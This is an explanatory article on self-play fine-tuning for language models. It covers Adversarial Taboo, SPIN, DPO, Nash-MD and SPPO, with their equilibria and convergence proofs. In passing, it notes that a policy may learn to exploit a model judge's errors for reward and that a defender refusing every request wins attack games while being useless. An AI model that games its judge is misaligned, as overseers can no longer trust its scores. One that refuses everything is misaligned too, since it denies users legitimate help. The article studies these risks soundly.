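# Self-play fine-tuning and adversarial self-play for language models

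## What self-play means for a language model

In self-play training, a model learns from the outcomes of games against copies of itself. Programs for checkers, backgammon and Go learned this way long before researchers began to apply the idea to large language models, around the start of 2024. Language models play by writing sentences instead of moving pieces.

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of one model play Adversarial Taboo. An attacker receives a target word and tries to make a defender say it, without using the word. The defender does not know the word, tries to work it out, and may guess once. In one round, the word was "credit". The attacker asked what a shopper usually gets in return when paying by card instead of cash, and the defender answered that the shopper gets a receipt. The attacker then asked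 what a good record of repaying debts gives a person access to. The defender's answer mentioned credit cards and loans, so it lost. A short program found the target word in the reply and scored the round +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender.

Both players were LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta that had already been trained on the game for two epochs. Cheng and colleagues trained the model only on the winner's side of each round, so it learned to attack from this round, which the attacker won, and to defend from rounds the defender won. Training made the attacker's two questions more probable in similar positions, with somewhat more weight on the second because it came closer to the win. The researchers' aim was to make the model better at reasoning tests that don't involve Taboo.

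### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. *Fine-tuning* is any further training that adjusts these probabilities after the model has learned from a large amount of general text.

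The simplest kind, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts by raising the probability of those answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that the loss is lowest when the model's distribution of responses matches the distribution in the data.

In *reinforcement learning* the policy writes its own responses, something scores each one with a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In Taboo the reward follows from the rules. For ordinary chat it usually starts with people. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe: human labellers pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer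 the higher score. The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, which is weighted by $\beta$ and grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty to zero for games in which code decides the winner. This is easier to justify than it would be with a reward model, because code stays accurate when the text gets strange.

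*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, and rearrange it so that the reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

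$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$ and the loss falls to about 0.63. The KL penalty is still present in the comparison with the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. DPO in this form takes its pairs from a fixed dataset and has no opponent, so it is not self-play. But self-play can use the same loss, because it accepts any pair of answers with a winner and a loser, including a pair produced by a game.

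### Zero-sum games, mixed motives and equilibrium

Adversarial Taboo is a *zero-sum* game, where whatever one player gains, the other loses. Most dealings between people are *mixed-motive*, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The figures here come from *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Each cell shows the years in jail for player A, then for player B.

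| | B confesses | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A confesses** | 7, 7 | 1, 8 |
| **A lies** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B confesses, A does better by confessing (7 years instead of 8). If B lies, A still does better by confessing (1 year instead of 2). The same holds for B, so both confess and serve 7 years each. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Both players would do better if both lied. But two copies of a model that each learn to shorten their own sentence would be expected to both confess, even when the training works as designed.

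In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent. In a symmetric game, that minimum is breaking even. A model that found such a strategy by playing itself could therefore play unfamiliar opponents safely. Equilibria of mixed-motive games carry no such guarantee. Two copies of a model that learn to drive on the left have found a good equilibrium, but each will do badly with a partner who learned to drive on the right.

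Even in a zero-sum game, a player can beat its last opponent without getting better. Zhang and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors as their example of a game with cycles. A player that always chooses the move that beats its own previous move goes from rock to paper to scissors, then to rock again. It beats its former self every time but makes no progress. The equilibrium is to mix all three moves at random.

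### Why self-play worked in backgammon and Go

Board games suit self-play. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) gave the reasons for using them: performance measures are clear-cut, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves, the end of the game and the result. His TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon from the results of games against itself, starting with random weights and therefore random play. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro reported that the network reached a strong intermediate level from a raw description of the board alone. After he added hand-crafted features to the input, he estimated its level as close to that of the best human players, so this famous result depended partly on human knowledge as well as self-play.

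Researchers had failed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn how to play well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo learned from databases of games, and AlphaGo Zero later learned from self-play. Its successor, AlphaZero, used one design for Go, chess and shogi.

Much of these programs' success came from the choice of opponent. A beginner learns little from a grandmaster who always wins or a random player who always loses. A copy of the learner is about as strong as the learner and improves at the same pace, so the games stay close enough to be informative without anyone designing a curriculum.

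### What changes with language

In chess the rules list the legal moves in any position, but in a language game any string of tokens is a possible move. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of LLaMA-2's, a reply of sixteen tokens can take about $10^{72}$ forms. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible states in shogi at $10^{71}$. Nearly all of those replies are gibberish, so a network that started from random weights, as TD-Gammon did, would almost never produce a sensible move to learn from. Language models start instead from human text, and often get more help before self-play begins. Cheng and colleagues found that their open models could not reliably follow the rules of Taboo, so they first trained them on games that the stronger model GPT-4 had played against itself. Fine-tuning a model on text from another, usually stronger, model is called *distillation*, and it makes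 it harder to claim that the game alone made the model better.

Often there is no rule for deciding the winner either. Cheng and colleagues chose Taboo partly because it has one. They observe that negotiation and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) usually need human judgments or a reward model to decide the result. This depends partly on how the task is designed. Code can score a negotiation over tokens with fixed private values, but not one over the terms of a real contract. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports that most self-play work on language models still targets code and mathematics, where automatic checks are available.

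The *referee* decides the outcome of a game, and it can be code, a human or a model. Code is cheap to run and consistent, but it applies rules literally. The Taboo program looked only for the target word, its plural and its tenses. In one round the word was "vaccine" and the defender's first reply contained "vaccination", but play continued and the defender won on its next turn by guessing the word. A human referee might have stopped the game at "vaccination" and given the win to the attacker. Human referees can apply the spirit of a rule, and for many purposes their approval is the goal, but they are slow and expensive for the number of games that training takes. A *model judge* is a trained model that acts as referee, such as a reward model, a safety classifier or a chatbot instructed to pick the better answer. It can score free text at scale, but it can also be wrong, and a policy that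 trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit its errors for reward. The problem is worse if the learner is its own judge. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on a model's own judgments can strengthen its existing mistaken beliefs. The categories overlap in practice, since a reward model trained on human choices stands in for human referees.

The last change is the purpose of the game. TD-Gammon was built to play backgammon, so a stronger player was a success by definition. A language model nearly always plays a game as a means to something else, such as better reasoning or safer behaviour with users. Improvement on tasks, opponents or people that were not part of the training game is called *transfer*, and winning the game does not ensure it. For example, a defender that refuses every request never loses an attack game but is useless as an assistant. Cheng and colleagues say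 they do not know whether their models also learned to cheat or bluff during training.

### Four sources of training signal

*Search Self-play* (2025) describes self-play for language models as one model that plays several roles and is updated based on outcomes determined by the rules of a game. Researchers also use the term more loosely for two separate models that improve against each other. In both cases, the training signal comes from one of four sources.

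| Training signal | Players | Referee | Result hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between model text and human text | The new model against its previous checkpoint | No separate judge: the dataset's answer always wins | Responses that the model cannot tell from the dataset's |
| Preference between two responses | Two policies, or two samples from one policy | A human, or a model judge trained on preferences | A policy that no rival beats more than half the time |
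| Win under fixed rules | One model in both seats | Code | Reasoning that carries over to other tasks |
| Success or failure of an attack | An attacker and a defender, from one model or two | Usually a model judge; sometimes a human or code | A defender that withstands attacks it has not met |

The method in the first row, which Chen and colleagues call SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), is the least like a game in the everyday sense. One of their prompts asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that buses have historically been the most popular, with a caveat that the writer has no current data. The old checkpoint's answer is a flat claim that 55% of commuters use cars. The new model is trained to prefer the first answer to the second, using a loss much like DPO's, and then becomes the old checkpoint for the next round. The procedure doesn't check whether the dataset's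 answer is true or whether a person wrote it (this one reads rather like a chatbot's), so the quality of the dataset limits how good the model can get.

When training uses preferences, there is no reference answer to copy, and a policy can in principle surpass its data, to the extent that the referee's judgments are reliable. Rafailov and colleagues mention that the goal in the table is classically called a "von Neumann winner", which is a policy that can expect to win at least half its comparisons with any other policy.

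The games with fixed rules can be very small. In Kuhn Poker, one of the games in *SPIRAL*, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can check, bet, call or fold. One model plays both seats, with a prompt that identifies its current seat, and it receives a reward only when the hand ends. The score is unambiguous, but three-card poker is very different from a mathematics exam.

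The common measure for attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that make the defending model fail. A person or an automated judge has to decide whether each reply counts as a failure, so the rate is only as reliable as those decisions.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a model that does well in these games also does well outside them. Proofs establish where training would end if every step went perfectly. Benchmark experiments measure whether scores on other tasks rise after real training, but a rise can also come from distillation or more training, so controlled comparisons are needed to separate these causes from the game. Tests with human partners show whether habits a model learned with a copy of itself still work with people. For attacks, there is also one run at production scale, OpenAI's with GPT-Red. For model judges, there are audits that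 compare their verdicts with correct answers hidden from them.

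## Theory of play against earlier checkpoints

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of prompts and answers, and it uses no other data. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent is the previous checkpoint, $\pi_t$, which writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$. The main player, the model in training, has to tell $y'$ from the dataset's answer $y$. The theory treats $y$ as a draw from a distribution of human answers, $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

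### From two players to one loss

The main player scores each answer with a function $f$, which should be high for an answer $y$ from the dataset and low for an answer $y'$ from the opponent. Chen and colleagues apply the logistic loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, to the gap $t=f(x,y)-f(x,y')$. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows but flattens out. Maximizing the average gap, $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)-f(x,y')]$, could instead push the opponent's scores down forever, because the gap has no upper limit.

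Then the opponent moves. Its next version should write answers that score well under $f$, with a KL penalty to keep it near the current version:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, with $f$ as the reward and the previous checkpoint as the reference policy. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

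The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so each answer's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all possible answers.

So far this needs two trained objects, a scoring function and a policy, and a real network may be unable to represent the exact solution. Chen and colleagues deal with both problems by allowing only scores of the form $f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model with weights $\theta$. If one puts that score into the solution above, everything cancels except $\pi_\theta$. The model that best separates the two kinds of answer is therefore already the next opponent, and a whole round becomes one minimisation:

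$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts $x$, dataset answers $y$, and answers $y'$ sampled from $\pi_t$. Only $\theta$ changes during the round. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the old checkpoint, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a change in that ratio affects the loss. As with DPO, the loss starts at $\log 2\approx 0.69$. At the end of the round, the trained model becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and generates a new set of answers.

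### The resting point

Chen and colleagues prove that training can stop only when the policy matches the data distribution. They assume that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing with a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss is, and that some setting of the weights reproduces $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, no policy has a lower loss than $\pi_t$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the two differ, there is a $\lambda$ for which another policy has a lower loss, so a perfect optimiser would change the policy.

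The proof that training leaves a matched policy unchanged uses symmetry. When the distributions match, $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so each pair of answers is equally likely in either order. Because the loss is convex, favouring one answer raises the loss on the swapped pair by at least as much as it lowers it on the original. For a policy that does not match, Chen and colleagues show that switching directly to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ lowers the loss if $\lambda$ is small enough.

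A prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, shows why that last condition matters. Human writers give A with probability 0.8, and the model gives each answer with probability 0.5. With $\lambda=3$, changing the model's probabilities to match the human ones would raise the loss from 0.69 to 0.77. A smaller change in the same direction would lower the loss, but the theorem doesn't assume that the model can represent the policies in between.

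The theorem also concerns exact averages and global minima, whereas real training uses a finite dataset and an optimiser that takes small local steps. It identifies a point where training would stop, but does not show that training reaches it.

### The size of each step

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues derive the exact result of a perfect round, and the two-answer example shows where it comes from. A pair with A from the dataset and B from the model turns up with probability $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the reverse pair with probability $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. The loss is lowest when the score gap between A and B equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, which is $\log 4$. In general, the best score for an answer is $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. But the score is also $\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$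 by construction. Equating the two gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

provided that the model can represent the policy on the right. Answers that the model gives too rarely become more probable, and answers that it gives too often become less so.

With $\lambda=2$, the exponent is $1/2$, so each ratio is replaced by its square root. After the first round, the shares are $0.5\times\sqrt{1.6}\approx0.632$ and $0.5\times\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.316$, which become 0.67 and 0.33 when rescaled to sum to 1. The table continues the calculation. The log-odds of A are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, and the human value is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

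| Rounds completed | Share of A | Log-odds of A | Distance from human log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.17 |

The distance halves each time, as taking logarithms of the update shows. The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus $1/\lambda$ of the remaining distance, so each round multiplies the distance by $(1-1/\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$, a single perfect round would reach the human shares. Between 1/2 and 1, the model would overshoot them by less each round and eventually settle. At exactly 1/2, it would swing from side to side by the same amount forever, and below 1/2, each overshoot would be larger than the error before it.

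Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove a version of this for any number of possible answers. For $\lambda\geq1$, each perfect round reduces the KL divergence from the data to the policy to at most $(1-1/\lambda)$ of its previous value. With repeated perfect rounds, the policy therefore converges to the data distribution, which the resting-point theorem does not prove. The bound is loose in the example, where it guarantees only that the first round will halve the divergence, but the round cuts it from 0.193 to 0.044.

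In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.1 for the first three rounds and raised it to 5.0 for the fourth and last, the only round that the convergence proof covers. At 0.1, each perfect round would multiply the error by −9. The two-answer model would go from even odds to about a million to one in favour of A, and in the next round to about $10^{48}$ to one against A.

This did not happen, presumably because no round came close to a perfect minimum. Training lasted two epochs per round with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which dropped to $10^{-7}$ for the last two rounds. The theory uses $\lambda$ to limit the step, but in practice these settings limit it. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues also kept the previous round's synthetic answers in the training set, so the model played against a mixture of its last two checkpoints.

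The logistic loss can also stop a round by itself. When Li and colleagues ran SPIN, the size of the loss gradient (the slope that drives each update) started near $10^4$ and fell to around $10^{-4}$. One would expect this if the model had learned to separate nearly every training pair, since the loss is almost flat for pairs that are already far apart. A vanishing gradient is therefore poor evidence that the policy has reached the human distribution.

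### Whether the loss goes flat near the data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *SPACE* that SPIN loses its training signal as it succeeds. If $y'$ is identical to $y$, the two terms in the loss cancel and leave it constant, so every policy is optimal and the policy may drift during training.

This is true of a pair of identical texts, but individual draws from two matching distributions can still differ. Suppose the model has reached the human shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Independent draws from the dataset and the model then agree 68% of the time, and those pairs give no training signal. In 16% of pairs the dataset gives A and the model gives B, and in another 16% the reverse happens. The two kinds of mismatch push the model equally in opposite directions, and with the logistic loss any move away from the human shares increases the total loss. The objection does hold for the plain average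 gap that Chen and colleagues started from, which would be flat at this point.

The worry still applies in a weaker form, because the opposing pulls never balance exactly in a finite sample. As the true difference between real and synthetic answers shrinks, more of what the model learns comes from chance differences. In tests for *SPACE*, SPIN's average benchmark score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell, which is consistent with this but could have other causes. *SPACE* addresses the problem by classifying each answer separately as real or synthetic, so that the loss no longer depends only on the gap between them.

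SPIN's training objective also doesn't match how a model generates text. The loss depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since the last checkpoint, while generation depends on the probability itself. An answer that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a much higher score than one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6, although it is still sixty times less likely to appear. The loss can even fall while the dataset answer and the model's own answer both become less probable, as long as the model's own answer falls by a larger factor. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this mismatch during training, when dataset answers had higher rewards than synthetic ones but lower likelihoods. Their method drops the comparison with the old checkpoint and adds a third answer, from the initial model, as a fixed point of comparison.

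### Relation to DPO and adversarial networks

With the logistic loss, SPIN's formula is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the winner, the model's answer as the loser and the previous checkpoint as the reference. SPIN therefore needs no preference labels. DPO's derivation also assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their hidden rewards, and SPIN's does not. Chen and colleagues add that DPO is meant to fit its preference data in a single pass, whereas SPIN must be iterative because each new checkpoint changes the losing answers. SPIN also allows other convex, decreasing losses, which make it less similar to DPO.

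SPIN labels answers by their origin, treating the dataset's answer as better than the model's. This requires no human raters, but Li and colleagues point out that the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. A human rater could choose the model's answer in such a case, whereas SPIN always trains against it.

The two-player setup comes from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which train a generator to produce convincing samples and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The two are usually separate networks trained in alternation. SPIN's main player corresponds to the discriminator and its opponent to the generator. Chen and colleagues note that with a linear loss, their scoring objective reduces to that of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant designed for stable training. But in SPIN both players are the same language model at different times, and the generator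 needs no separate training because the KL-penalised update has an exact solution. The opponent stays frozen throughout each round, so it can't adapt to the main player during that round.

### The ceiling and the imitation objection

Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed target distribution limits how well the method can perform. If training ends when the policy matches the data, further rounds cannot make the policy better than the data. They suggest overcoming this limit with a target that changes during training.

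The target responses in these experiments came from UltraChat200k, a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models, rather than people, wrote. The base model was a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The procedure needed no new help from a stronger model, but it trained the base model towards answers a stronger model had already written, so some of any improvement may be distillation.

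The ceiling applies to the distribution of answers, so a model can score higher on average than its data without contradicting the theorem. If A is the correct answer in the example, a perfectly trained model that samples its answers is right 80% of the time, like the human writers, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer. It still can't learn a fact or method that is missing from both the data and its earlier training.

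Li and colleagues go further and argue that SPIN is imitation learning in the form of a game. They place it within *adversarial imitation learning*, a framework used earlier in robotics, in which a reward function is trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner is trained to increase that reward. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly classes SPIN as a way to recover a policy that performs at the level of its demonstrations.

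This seems right as a claim about where training ends. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset has the same ideal endpoint, so the game can't lead to a better one. At $\lambda=1$, a single perfect round of SPIN would reach that endpoint.

SPIN could still be a better way to reach the same endpoint as supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the dataset's answers and lowers that of others only as a side effect, while SPIN directly lowers the probability of answers that the current model tends to give. Those answers change every round, so SPIN can keep targeting the model's current errors. Chen and colleagues report that another epoch of supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered their model's average benchmark score, while SPIN raised it. The theory of perfect minima cannot explain that difference, because it predicts the same endpoint for both methods.

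Li and colleagues also ran six rounds of their own variant, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss and bounded targets. Benchmark scores levelled off after the third round, which they take as support for the ceiling. This is weak evidence of where the ceiling is, because gains also shrink in the worked example while the policy is still short of its target, and a model can stall because of its size or its optimiser. Their general convergence theorem doesn't show where the ceiling is either, since it applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, and in practice people use the last one.

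## Theory of preference games and their equilibria

In a preference game, a judge compares two model-written answers instead of always favouring the dataset's, which avoids SPIN's ceiling. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defined the version that most later work builds on.

### The game

Two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, answer the same prompt $x$ with $y$ and $y'$. A preference model $P(y\succ y'|x)$ takes the prompt and both answers as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer $y$ to $y'$. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better answer, then fine-tuning it on human choices. The model must satisfy $P(y\succ y'|x)=1-P(y'\succ y|x)$, so an answer compared with itself has a preference probability of $1/2$.

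Averaging over prompts and answers gives the win rate of one policy against another, $P(\pi\succ\pi')$. The first player's payoff is this win rate and the second player's is one minus it, so the game is in effect zero-sum. The aim is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because its opponent might be a copy of it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees at least one half. That policy is the "von Neumann winner" in the table of training signals, and two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

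### Why one score per answer can fail

The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a win probability. Scores lie on a line. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the model has to predict that A beats C. Pairwise preferences don't have to work that way. In this example, each cell shows how often the answer on the left beats the answer at the top:

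| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 80% | 30% | 53.3% |
| **B** | 20% | 50% | 60% | 43.3% |
| **C** | 70% | 40% | 50% | 53.3% |

Suppose answer A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. A policy that always gives the same answer then loses to some rival more often than it wins. The equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Against that mixture, A wins $\frac16(0.5)+\frac13(0.8)+\frac12(0.3)=0.5$ of the time, B wins $\frac16(0.2)+\frac13(0.5)+\frac12(0.6)=0.5$, and C wins $\frac16(0.7)+\frac13(0.4)+\frac12(0.5)=0.5$. Since no single answer wins more than half the time against the equilibrium, no mixture of them can either.

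A ties for the best average against uniformly drawn opponents, yet it gets the smallest share at equilibrium. Its average is high because it beats B heavily, but the most common opponent at equilibrium is C, which beats A.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If pairs are drawn uniformly, A and C therefore get the same score, and B's score is about 0.41 lower. The fitted model predicts that A and C each beat B 60% of the time and are evenly matched with each other. All three predictions are wrong, and B actually beats C more often than it loses.

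The scores also depend on which answers are in the data. If someone adds a paraphrase of B that performs exactly as B does, A's average rises to 60% and C's falls to 50%. A reward maximiser would now clearly favour A, although nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. At equilibrium, B and its paraphrase would just split B's one-third probability. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model largely avoids this problem, because its correct output for a pair doesn't depend on how often other answers appear. They concede that a model trained on finite data will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it saw.

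Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks the answers C, A, B, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The cycle in the table above is slightly too strong to come from consistent people alone. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the percentages could add up to at most 200, but they add up to 210. Some of the raters would have to be inconsistent, or the judge could be a model with cyclic preferences.

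How often real answers form cycles is an empirical question, and Munos and colleagues describe intransitivity in human preferences as a long-standing research subject. Even without a cycle, the equilibrium can differ from the answer with the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C every time. The equilibrium always plays A, because neither B nor C beats it more than half the time. But B has the higher average win rate, 66% to A's 51%, counting each answer as winning half the time against itself. It isn't obvious that the equilibrium is better here. Someone who cares about margins could reasonably choose B, since it loses only narrowly to A and is far better than C.

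### Chasing the latest checkpoint

The simplest way to train for this game is to make each new checkpoint the best response to the previous one, but this can cycle, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the three-answer example, a model that starts by always answering A would switch to C, then to B, then back to A, beating its predecessor 70%, 60% and 80% of the time.

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, avoids this by playing against an equal mixture of all past policies. If the learner starts from A and switches whenever two answers tie, it plays C five times, then B four times, then A twice. After twelve policies, the mixture contains three As, four Bs and five Cs, close to the equilibrium's 2:4:6. The best rival beats this mixture only 51.7% of the time. But the twelfth policy alone always answers A, which loses to C 70% of the time.

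Convergence of the average policy differs from *last-iterate* convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for large language models.

### Nash-MD and the pull of a reference policy

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, converges in the last iterate, but for a modified game. Each player pays a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

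$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\mu).$$

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique but also shifts it. With a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, the example's equilibrium becomes roughly 28% A, 24% B and 48% C. A rival that always answers C beats this policy 53% of the time on the judge's raw preferences, but it gains nothing in the modified game because its added penalty outweighs its higher win rate. In general, a rival's raw win rate against the modified equilibrium can exceed one half by at most $\tau$ times the rival's divergence from the reference.

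Each round of Nash-MD has two steps. The first builds an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

The second starts from that mixture and raises the probability of answers that do well against it, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)\big).$$

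The constant pull towards $\mu$ damps the swings that would otherwise carry the policy around the cycle. No past checkpoints are necessary apart from the reference. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\|\pi_{t+1})\;\le\;(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2,$$

where $\pi_\tau^*$ is the equilibrium of the modified game. The first term shrinks the existing error, while the second allows for new error from taking a step of finite size. If the step size falls over time as $2/(\tau(t+2))$, the divergence after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.

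This proves convergence but gives little indication of its speed in practice. With $\tau=0.1$, the bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, but in the three-answer example the uniform starting policy is already within 0.05 of the modified equilibrium.

The theorem also assumes a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate probability for every possible answer. The version for language models takes gradient steps on a neural network and mixes the two policies one token at a time, which gives a slightly different opponent from mixing them over whole answers. It also keeps the weight on the reference fixed, whereas in the theorem that weight falls from 1 to 0.02 by step 98. A fixed weight of 0 would be ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 would be training against the initial model only. Values between 0.125 and 0.375 did best in Munos and colleagues' summarisation tests.

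### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, return to the game without a penalty. Their method, SPPO, uses the *multiplicative-weights* update, in which the opponent is simply the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t|x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

The normaliser $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In practice the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge compares them with one another to estimate each answer's win rate $\hat P$. The new model then minimises a squared error:

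$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t|x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

An answer that wins more than half its comparisons should become more probable, one that wins fewer than half should become less probable, and one that wins exactly half should keep its current probability. Giving each answer its own target avoids a problem with the SPIN and DPO losses, which can fall while both answers in a pair become less probable.

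To get this loss, Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$. They justify this by assuming that each answer either always beats or always loses to another, with equal chance. With enough samples, every answer would then win about half its comparisons, and there would be nothing to learn. Whenever some answers are better than others, $\log Z_t$ is larger than $\eta/2$, and the targets describe probabilities that add up to more than 1, so no policy can meet them all exactly. The excess is small when $\eta$ is small. With $\eta=1$ and a uniform policy in the three-answer example, the probabilities add up to 1.001.

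The convergence theorem assumes an exact normaliser and applies to the average of $T$ policies. The *duality gap* of this average is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

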